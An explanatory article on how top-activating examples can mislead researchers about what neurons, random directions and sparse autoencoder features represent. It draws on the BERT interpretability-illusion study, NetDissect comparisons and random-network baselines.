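# How example inputs can mislead about what a neural network represents

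## How researchers infer a unit's meaning from examples

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. It learns its rules during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and the engineers who ran the training mostly cannot say what a given part of the network does. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One of their oldest methods, still widely used, is to collect the inputs that activate a part most strongly and look for what they have in common. If the top twenty sentences for some part all concern chess, researchers may infer that the part represents chess, but this inference can be wrong even though the sentences do share that topic.

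The method has a forerunner in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins its survey of the method in artificial networks with that experiment. Artificial networks are much easier to study than a cat's brain. As Anthropic's plain-language post *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

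### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is the simplest part of a network to study. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is one number, the neuron's activation on that input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron has a separate activation for each token, so researchers usually take the highest activation in a passage as the value for the whole passage.

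A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times neuron 12, minus 0.5 times neuron 40, plus small amounts of several hundred others. Like a single neuron's activation, the sum is one number per input. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

Researchers became interested in directions largely because single neurons were hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a well-known vision network, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it appears to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept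 its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, rarely appear together.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to more than one context. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the mixed neuron even without superposition.

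A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding the combinations. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Write *x* for the list of activations in one layer at one token. The SAE turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers, one for each *i*:

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is a set of learned weights, *b* and *c*ᵢ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. From these numbers the SAE then tries to rebuild what it started with:

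*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the *f*ᵢ, so only a few *f*ᵢ are above zero at any token. Each *f*ᵢ is a feature. Its weights *w*ᵢ determine when it is active, and its direction *d*ᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE that split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

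A "unit" here is anything inside a network whose activity a researcher reads as one number, such as a neuron or an SAE feature. A unit fires on an input when that number is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher sets. A neuron is part of the model, whereas an SAE feature is a learned approximation, and a bad one may reflect the SAE's training more than the model. Researchers also now dispute how much better features are than neurons, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do.

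### From a corpus to a label

Researchers usually start with a corpus, a large collection of texts or images. They run all of it through the network, record the unit's activation on each item, and read the items with the highest activations, typically ten to twenty. These items are called the top-activating examples. The researchers then describe what these examples share in a few words, which become the unit's label. Any input used as evidence of a unit's meaning in this way is called an exemplar.

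Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model in sequences of 128. Wherever a feature fires, they extract that token with the ten before it and the ten after. For each feature they keep fifteen snippets, the ten with the strongest firing and five more chosen in a way that favours strong firing. In vision, according to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers usually look at the nine images that activate a unit most strongly. For one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues print five of the top 20 snippets, and all five mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

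*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, describes studying example inputs as the simplest way to explain what activates a unit. It stresses that the resulting explanation is a hypothesis and criticizes the field for too often presenting hypotheses as conclusions.

One variant generates an input instead of searching a corpus for one, and for images it is called feature visualization. A program starts with an image of random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Each step is *x* ← *x* + ε ∂*a*/∂*x*, where *x* is the image, ε is the step size and *a* is the activation. This procedure tends to produce speckled patterns that excite the unit but don't resemble anything recognizable, so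 researchers add a penalty for unnatural images, for instance for roughness. Generating inputs gives researchers more control than a corpus does, since a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch excited the unit, and the corpus may not contain the most informative image.

In the other variant, researchers give the exemplars to a language model instead of a person and ask it for a short description, because a large model has far too many units for people to label. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The company released GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2, along with scores for how well each label predicted the neuron's activations.

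As of late 2026, little of this has changed. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the internals of language models, lets users search over 50 million units and covers recent models such as Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. A typical page shows a unit's top-activating examples, the output tokens it promotes most, the share of tokens on which it fires, and a box where users can test their own text. A language model has usually written the label at the top of the page. The site publishes its labelling methods, including *np_acts-logits-general*, which gives the labelling model the 24 tokens around each activation peak and the ten output tokens that the unit promotes most.

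The evidence for a feature's label can constrain it only loosely. For one feature of Gemma 2, a small model from Google DeepMind, Neuronpedia displays three labels from three language models: phrases related to webpage elements and structures; "page" or "pages"; and page variations and constructs. The labels are similar but imply different predictions about a sentence such as "she turned the page". The feature fires on 0.114% of tokens, which would be about 5,400 firings in Neuronpedia's corpus for this feature of about 4.7 million tokens. A labelling model sees a handful of these.

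Neuronpedia's label for one feature of the larger Gemma 3 is several hundred words of unfinished deliberation by the labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The words at the feature's ten strongest activations were "Lookout", "alan", "something", "locked" (four times), "time" (twice) and "DIAG". The model proposed formulas, such as a specific word plus its expected continuation, then questioned them, and the text breaks off partway through. It was stored as the label because of a software accident, and most labels on the same page are short ("garnishes or decorations", "browser developer tools"). The text gives a rare view of how much searching can precede a short label.

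*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) treats machine-written labels as the common practice and also corrects one. A feature labelled as relating to physical action or exertion was active on the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", and its top activations suggested that it fires on verbs that go with a body part. The correction may well be right, but it rests on the same kind of evidence as the original label. Some researchers now sample more widely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling models received up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations.

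### Three claims in one label

Someone who labels a unit "Arabic script" could mean that the unit fires only on Arabic script, that it fires whenever Arabic script is present, or that the model uses it to process Arabic script. People seldom say which they mean, and the claims are independent enough that each needs its own evidence. Bricken and colleagues test them separately, and with unusual care, on a feature with this label.

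The claim that a unit fires only on a given concept is about specificity, the proportion of the unit's activating inputs that fit the label. To measure it, a researcher needs a sample of everything that makes the unit fire, weakly or strongly, and some way to judge each item. Arabic script is easy to judge because a computer can recognise its characters. It accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature is active. The feature's specificity ranges from 25% where it is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. For vaguer concepts, a person or a model has to judge each item. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations per feature against a rubric.

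Sensitivity is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires. To measure it, a researcher has to start with the concept and gather instances of it without consulting the unit. A list of exemplars cannot replace this step because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a feature's activating examples contain no information about the inputs it misses. In a random sample, for example, the Arabic feature did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired in exactly those places. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure than specificity, partly because it is difficult to collect text about a concept in an unbiased way. They used only a basic check, which the Golden Gate Bridge feature passed by firing strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

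Both figures depend on the label's wording as well as the unit. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label is "the word *stop*", every firing fits it, but the feature doesn't fire on most of the inputs that fit. If the label is narrowed to "*stop* after *don't*", the feature fires on every input that fits, but its firings after "won't" no longer fit the label. A low score can therefore result from a poorly worded label.

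Counting examples cannot show whether the model uses the unit, because that is a question about cause. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE, which learns from activations alone, could in theory pick up structure in the data that has no bearing on what the network does. To test whether a unit matters, researchers intervene by setting its activation by hand and observing whether the model's output changes. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. An intervention meant to push behaviour in a chosen way is called steering. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Such an extreme setting puts a model into a state that it would not reach by itself, which is a reason to read these results with some care.

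*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes a similar distinction between the claim that a neuron fires on "all and only" the texts that refer to a concept and the claim that the neuron plays a causal part in how the model handles that concept. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben uses the distinction to define representation in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). Under his definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A page of exemplars offers partial evidence for the first condition and none for the second.

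### An invented example

A list of examples can look convincing even when the label it suggests is wrong, as these invented numbers illustrate. A corpus has 1,000,000 sentences, of which 2,000 are about chess. A unit fires on 10,000 sentences. Its activation is near 9 on the 500 that are about chess and near 3 on the other 9,500, which cover mixed subjects.

| | Unit fires | Unit silent | Total |
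|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 500 (near 9) | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Other subjects | 9,500 (near 3) | 988,500 | 998,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the sentences are sorted by activation, the first 500 are all about chess. Someone who read the top 20 would confidently label the unit "chess", and would be even more confident after reading the top 200. But specificity is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%, and sensitivity is 500 out of 2,000, or 25%.

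The label has some basis. Chess makes up 0.2% of the corpus but 5% of the firings, which is 25 times its share of the text (for the real Arabic feature the same ratio is above 600). Raising the threshold would also improve specificity. If only activations above 6 count as firing, every firing is about chess, so specificity rises to 100% while sensitivity stays at 25%. This has some justification, since Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most because they have a larger effect on the output, though they can make a strong case for it only in a one-layer model like theirs. In the invented case, the argument supports the label only weakly. If each firing is weighted by its activation, chess contributes 500 × 9 = 4,500 against 9,500 × 3 = 28,500 for everything else, about 14% of the total.

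Researchers could easily have discovered the weak firings by reading 20 sentences drawn at random from the 10,000. On average, one of the 20 would be about chess, and about 36% of such samples would include none. The 1,500 chess sentences on which the unit doesn't fire are harder to find, because no list of inputs that make it fire, however long, would include them. The table also doesn't show whether the model uses the unit. To test that, researchers would have to set the unit to zero while the model processes text about chess and see whether its predictions get worse.

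The choice of corpus also affects specificity, even when the network stays the same. Suppose the unit still fires on 25% of chess sentences and just under 1% of all others, but the researcher uses a corpus of a million sentences, half of them about chess. The unit now fires on 125,000 chess sentences and about 4,800 others, so its specificity is 96%.

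## One BERT neuron, three datasets, three meanings

A different dataset can change a neuron's label as well as its specificity. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to represent one thing in questions from a website, another in encyclopedia passages and a third in novels. BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns a passage into lists of numbers rather than writing text. Other programs use these numbers, for example to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones.

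The neuron is number 221 in the last of BERT's twelve layers. The team ran BERT on questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and looked at the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly. Three were about the meaning of a song: "Angel" by Eric Clapton, "King of the Hill" by Johnny Cash and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Anyone who looked only at these sentences would probably have labelled the neuron "song titles", or perhaps "questions about the meaning of something".

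With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about other things. Three begin with a date and report an event: Everton football club enters talks about a new stadium on 16 June 2006, a British pilot rams a German bomber on 15 September 1940, and the manager of the band Queen puts out a newsletter on 20 August 2010. In the novels, one character pulls a document out of a briefcase, another takes a business card from a pocket, and another takes a walkie-talkie out of a coat. The paper doesn't name this pattern, but in each sentence someone takes out an object.

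The researchers found this by accident. Their pilot experiments on a single dataset suggested clear meanings for many neurons, but many of those meanings disappeared when the team tried to confirm them on a second dataset. They called the effect an "interpretability illusion".

The researchers claim that a pattern in neuron 221's top sentences may reflect the dataset and the layout of BERT's representations much more than anything particular to the neuron. This is a stronger claim than saying the neuron is polysemantic, which would make each label incomplete but true. The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from directions that the researchers chose at random.

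### What blind annotators found

To find out how common the effect was, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They used the standard BERT-base model without fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). BERT puts a special token at the start of every input, and the team used the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at that token as the sentence's embedding, a numerical summary of the sentence.

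A "neuron" in this study is one of those 768 numbers. A random direction combines all 768 with random weights. For both kinds of unit, the team kept a dataset's top ten sentences and also drew sets of ten sentences at random for comparison.

Two of six annotators examined each set of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-activating or random. They could report any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, including length or a phrase such as "coat of arms". The patterns they reported included population statistics, nested quotation marks, Windows 8, Olympic facts, very long sentences and flirtation.

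| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Mean sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns covered about as many of the ten sentences. BERT wasn't trained to use these particular directions. A random direction will overlap slightly with those the model does use, but it would be strange if four out of five detected a recognisable topic. Coherent top-activating examples are therefore poor evidence that a unit is special, at least in this layer of BERT.

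The samples are small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the BERT paper reports no confidence intervals. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives 95% intervals of about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Neurons could be somewhat better or worse than random directions, but both clearly score higher than random sentences.

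One person can also easily find a pattern in random sentences. Both annotators found one in only 14% of the random sets, but at least one annotator did in 52%. Across their 58 individual judgements of random sentences, the annotators reported a pattern 19 times, or about a third of the time. A researcher who labels units alone risks a similar rate of false alarms.

Agreement also depended on the dataset. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets from the two Wikipedia collections, but in only three of the six from novels. The novels also had the lowest rate for random directions, at two sets out of six.

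The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, after merging descriptions that meant the same thing. It is unclear how far to rely on this average. The 25 neuron sets divide among the datasets as 5, 8, 6 and 6. If each set belonged to a different neuron, nobody would have seen any neuron in two datasets. So either some neurons recur among the 25 sets, and the average covers far fewer than 25 neurons, or the average includes further annotations. A single set could also yield more than one pattern. The example of neuron 221 is more persuasive, because readers can compare its sentences themselves.

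### Why each dataset gives its own pattern

Someone trying to learn what "north" means from a list of Italy's northernmost villages might conclude that it has something to do with speaking German, because those villages are mostly German-speaking and lie in the Alps. Norway's northernmost towns are mostly fishing ports. Each list is coherent because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, and the lists differ because Italy and Norway are in different parts of the map. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT's embeddings produce the illusion in much the same way, and that the annotators contributed to it.

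The four datasets occupy different parts of the embedding space. When the team reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, the sentences clustered neatly by dataset. A linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries, also identified a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. This makes sense, since Quora contains only questions and novels contain a lot of quoted speech.

Researchers can't always use activation values to decide which pattern is right. If the Quora songs activated neuron 221 far more strongly than the Wikipedia dates, a researcher might defend "songs" as the better label. But when the team compared every pair of datasets for every neuron, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases, so neither list was clearly stronger. In the other 62%, all of one dataset's top ten activations were higher than any of the other's. Pooling the two datasets in those cases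 would have hidden the disagreement, because the combined top ten would have come from only one of them.

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ between datasets, but not why each dataset has a pattern. For the patterns themselves, the team points to what it calls local semantic coherence: sentences with nearby embeddings tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction will often be neighbours, and when they are, they will have something in common.

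The researchers tested this by comparing two sets of similarity scores, using the dot product of two embeddings as the measure of similarity. One set held the scores between a top-activating sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full 768-dimensional space. The other held the scores among the top-activating sentences. If the top ten are simply a neighbourhood, the two histograms should look alike. The team measured the overlap as

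*L* = Σ min(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*)) / Σ max(*h*₁(*i*), *h*₂(*i*))

where *h*₁(*i*) and *h*₂(*i*) are the heights of the two histograms in bin *i*. Identical histograms give 1, and histograms with no overlap give 0. For instance, two histograms with heights 4, 6, 0 and 0, 6, 4 give 6/14, or about 0.43.

This locality score averaged 0.026 for directions in which the annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others (*p* = 0.0004). The difference went the same way in all four datasets, although it was not significant at the 0.05 level in the two Wikipedia collections (*p* = 0.090 and 0.064). Top sentences with a visible pattern therefore come closer to forming a neighbourhood than those without one. The team concludes that the patterns arise "primarily" from local geometry, which seems too strong, because both averages are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1 and the paper doesn't report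 what a purely local pattern would score.

The researchers also acknowledge that a high score on the test can't by itself show that a pattern is merely local, because a concept with its own stable direction could put similar sentences next to each other too. But they argue that a stable concept can't be the source when a direction's apparent meaning changes from one dataset to the next.

The team checked whether a few unusual sentences might have produced the whole effect by counting how often the same ones appeared in the neurons' top tens. With 768 neurons and ten sentences each, the Quora dataset has 7,680 top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric filled 56 of them, a request for songs similar to a Noel Gallagher song filled 40, and a question about the television series *Skins* filled 32. On average, these three are further from the other Quora questions than any others in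 the dataset. The most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of the places.

The three most frequent outliers all ask about music or television and contain quotation marks, much like the song questions that activated neuron 221. The neuron's song pattern could owe much to this kind of question, which lies at the edge of the Quora data and turns up for many neurons. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion. The 7,680 places contained 4,551 different sentences, and the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of sentences.

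The remaining cause is the annotators, who differed widely in how readily they reported patterns. The most cautious recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, reported in the paper as 0.56 per direction, and the most generous recorded 40 for 25, or 1.6 per direction. Some of this spread may have arisen because the annotators did not all see the same sets. A tendency to see patterns cannot explain the gap between 80% and 14%, because the same people judged top-activating and random sentences without knowing which was which, so the tendency adds patterns to every condition.

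### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

If a direction's top sentences can mislead, the direction may still track something real. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point in the embedding space, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
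- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that one dataset occupies. Among Quora questions it might lead towards mathematics, and among sentences from novels it might lead nowhere in particular.
- A local concept is a cluster without a direction. Sentences about mathematics sit close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

To look for the two kinds of concept that have directions, the researchers sorted each dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, split the list into five equal parts, and counted how often a given token appeared in each part. A neuron-token pair passed if the count rose at every step from the lowest part to the highest, or fell at every step. Five different counts can occur in 120 orders, and only two pass, so 1.7% of pairs would be expected to pass by chance. The researchers used 915 tokens that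 appear at least 100 times in every dataset.

Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of pairs passed, far above chance. Between 7% and 11% passed in two datasets, 3% to 4% in three, and only 1.9% in all four. Most of the steady relationships between neurons and words in one dataset therefore did not hold across the others, as we would expect from dataset-level concepts.

The remaining 1.9% is still substantial, at about 13,000 of the roughly 700,000 possible pairs. Most of these pairs moved in a consistent direction, with 0.8% of all pairs rising in every dataset and another 0.8% falling in every dataset. If a token's behaviour were independent across datasets, multiplying the single-dataset rates would give about 0.06% consistent pairs. The observed 1.6% is about 25 times higher, so BERT does seem to have some directions that keep part of their meaning across very different kinds of text.

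These stable directions mostly involve ordinary words and punctuation. The quotation mark passed in all four datasets for 125 neurons, more than any other token, followed by "can" (120), "is" (99), "are" (98) and "was" (97). The team suggests that BERT may have global directions for pervasive features such as pronouns and common verbs. But word counts are only a rough stand-in for concepts. A neuron that responded only to sentence length could pass the test for many common words, because longer sentences contain more of them.

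Someone reading the top ten sentences could easily miss a stable direction. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may share something other than the concept that the direction represents. A direction may also combine several concepts. The paper describes a hypothetical direction that combines ten global concepts, in a dataset where each sentence expresses exactly one. The top ten could then contain one sentence for each concept, and an annotator would see no pattern. Top-activating examples can thus suggest a meaning for a random direction or hide the meaning of a real one.

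Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets, which would have been enough to reject "song titles" for neuron 221. As Shi and colleagues observe, this check does not show whether the model uses the direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues did not intervene on any of their units.

### Evidence from other networks

It is unclear how widely the result applies. It comes from one model, which was already about three years old in 2021, and the annotators saw fewer than a hundred sets of sentences. The team checked earlier layers 2 and 7 only informally, and believed the illusion occurs there too. The study also used a single embedding for each sentence, whereas per-token activations let researchers see which word made a unit fire and rule out some of the vaguer patterns.

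Studies also differ in what they call a neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use the word only for a unit in the middle of one of the model's processing blocks, and they read its value after a nonlinear function has acted on it. The neurons in the BERT study are coordinates of the last layer's output, where no such function acts on each number separately. This gives less reason to expect one of those coordinates to differ from a random direction, so the close match between 80% and 82% may not hold for neurons in the stricter sense.

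Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite the study among the observations that led researchers away from single neurons, a move that they and others now question. But the study gave little reason to prefer other directions, since random ones produced the illusion just as often.

Bolukbasi and colleagues called for replications with other sentence models, token-level embeddings, earlier layers and other kinds of input, such as images. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a full replication of the annotation experiment on a newer language model, though several studies have tested parts of the question.

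The closest parallel comes from images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the neurons of a network that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used NetDissect, a program that compares the image regions where a neuron is highly active with regions that people have outlined and named. It scores each concept by dividing the area where the two sets of regions overlap by the total area they cover, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the neuron's label. The team ran NetDissect once with the ADE20k dataset and once with the Pascal dataset.

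For 123 neurons, both datasets produced a label. The two labels were very different for 60 of these neurons according to the paper's main text, and for 69 according to its appendix. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" in one dataset and "horse" in the other, and neuron 384 was labeled "washer" and "bicycle". Other neurons got nearly the same label in both, such as neuron 9, which was labeled "plant" and "potted plant". A fixed formula chose the labels, so overeager annotators cannot explain the differences.

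Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether these 69 neurons were simply polysemantic. They scored each neuron's labels on the dataset that had not produced them. All but seven scores were below 0.04, NetDissect's usual cutoff, and the team took this as a sign that the neurons do not respond to both concepts. But this check can miss a second concept, because the score depends on how common the concept is. If a dataset contains hardly any horses, a neuron that fires on every horse and every pool table will still score near zero for "horse", since horses make up so little of the area where it is active. Some concepts are far more common in one dataset than in another, such as dogs, which appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Some of the 69 neurons may therefore respond to two concepts, with each dataset revealing only one.

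The evidence is more mixed for sparse autoencoder features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models label and score about 250 features per experiment in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their examples came from four corpora: the Pile (a large mixed collection), web text, Wikipedia and computer code. One score measures how well a model can predict a feature's activations from its label. On that score, the top ten features with the Pile and the top ten with web text overlapped only 0.68 times as much as two random sets of ten would. But under most of the scoring methods, drawing a fresh sample from the same corpus also changed the top ten almost completely. Much of the instability may therefore come from sampling noise rather than from differences between the corpora.

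The labels themselves stayed similar in meaning across corpora, according to two automatic measures. That is some evidence against an illusion as dramatic as neuron 221's, though two labels can score as similar on such measures even when they differ in the one word that matters. Changing the corpus can also leave a researcher with no examples from which to label a feature. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile and 215 had one in Wikipedia.

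*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar loss for Gemma 2 9B, many of whose features were less active on a second corpus than on the Pile. The features that were active were about as interpretable as they had been on the Pile. This does not show that they kept the same labels, because neuron 221 was easy to interpret in all three of its datasets and still seemed to mean something different in each.

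## Random directions and untrained networks also give coherent examples

In BERT, the top sentences for random directions were coherent about as often as those for neurons (82% of the time), so coherence was not evidence that a unit was special. To check whether the same holds elsewhere, researchers repeat the whole procedure with a random direction or an untrained network as a baseline. They count coherence as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

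Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after seeing coherent examples = odds before × P(coherent | meaningful) / P(coherent | random)

Suppose a unit is as likely to be meaningful as not, and 90% of meaningful units give coherent examples. If only 10% of random directions do, a unit with coherent examples has a 90% probability of being meaningful. If 80% of random directions do, that probability is only about 53%.

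The right baseline depends on the claim. Researchers can compare a neuron with random directions in the same trained network to test whether the neuron is special among directions. To test whether training mattered, they need an untrained network, whose weights are still random, because the neuron and the random directions are both in a network that has been trained.

### Top images and rotated neurons

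Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions, first in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each neuron they studied, they looked for the images that activated it most. For a random direction *v*, they looked for the images with the highest φ(*x*) · *v*, where φ(*x*) is the list of activations in one layer on image *x*. The top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Top images for both neurons and random directions also shared features in AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

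The evidence was thin because the researchers judged the images by eye, printed four rows of digits for each kind of unit, and did not report how many directions looked coherent. Some of their labels were also loose. They described one random direction as "sensitive to upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and they gave different labels to two neurons whose top images were nearly all 2s.

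Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested the same idea in *Network Dissection* and got the opposite result. They used NetDissect, the labelling program that Ramaswamy and colleagues later ran on two datasets, and counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if its score for that concept passed the usual cutoff.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 neurons in one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then replaced the layer's activations *f*(*x*) with *Qf*(*x*), where *Q* is a random rotation matrix. Each new unit is a random direction, but together the units carry the same information as the original neurons. The rest of the network can undo the rotation by applying *Q*ᵀ first and give exactly the same outputs. The number of different concepts with a detector still fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller falls.

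A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. The researchers also retrained the upper layers from scratch, which raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original neurons and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The upper layers could therefore learn about as well from random directions as from the original neurons.

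Both results can be right, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while NetDissect scores a unit over a whole dataset. In one example from the longer version, the top images for a random combination of neurons showed heads as consistently as a good head detector's would. But over the whole dataset, the combination matched heads less well than the best single neuron did, because its specificity or sensitivity was worse.

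People can also describe almost any pattern, whereas NetDissect had a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. A direction for "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" would match none of them. Bau and colleagues also counted distinct concepts, so the total would fall if many rotated units detected the same few things. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how much less interpretable a typical unit became. Still, it is reasonable evidence that neurons in this layer are special in a way that their top images alone don't reveal.

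*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) mentions a common explanation for why some neurons are interpretable, which is that networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately and so treat neurons differently from other directions. The BERT coordinates had no such function applied to them.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

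SAE features are not random directions, because the SAE learns them from the model's activations. But an SAE might find tidy features even in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They trained SAEs on each ordinary model and on three random versions of it:

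- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of matching mean and variance;
- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input.

They also included a control that they expected to fail, in which they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the word "small" became a different list of numbers each time it appeared.

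The team sampled 100 features from each SAE and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each feature. The same model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

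For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored worse than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in small models may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who made a similar comparison on a one-layer model, found that label scores distinguished the trained model from the random one.

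One feature in the random models fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Another feature fired on "small", and its label included adjectives describing size. Someone who read only these labels might think an untrained network had a concept of authority or size.

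Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. Their results suggest that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones, and they don't claim otherwise.

### What a random network passes on

A random network can still preserve a lot of structure from its input. "Stark" enters as the same list of numbers each time, even if that list is random, and the layers process it with the same random weights each time. The result can still be recognisable many layers later. In a simplified case, write the input as *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list that says which few things are present and each column of *D* is the direction for one of them. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* gives

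*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same, and researchers can use an SAE to look for it in the output much as they could in the input.

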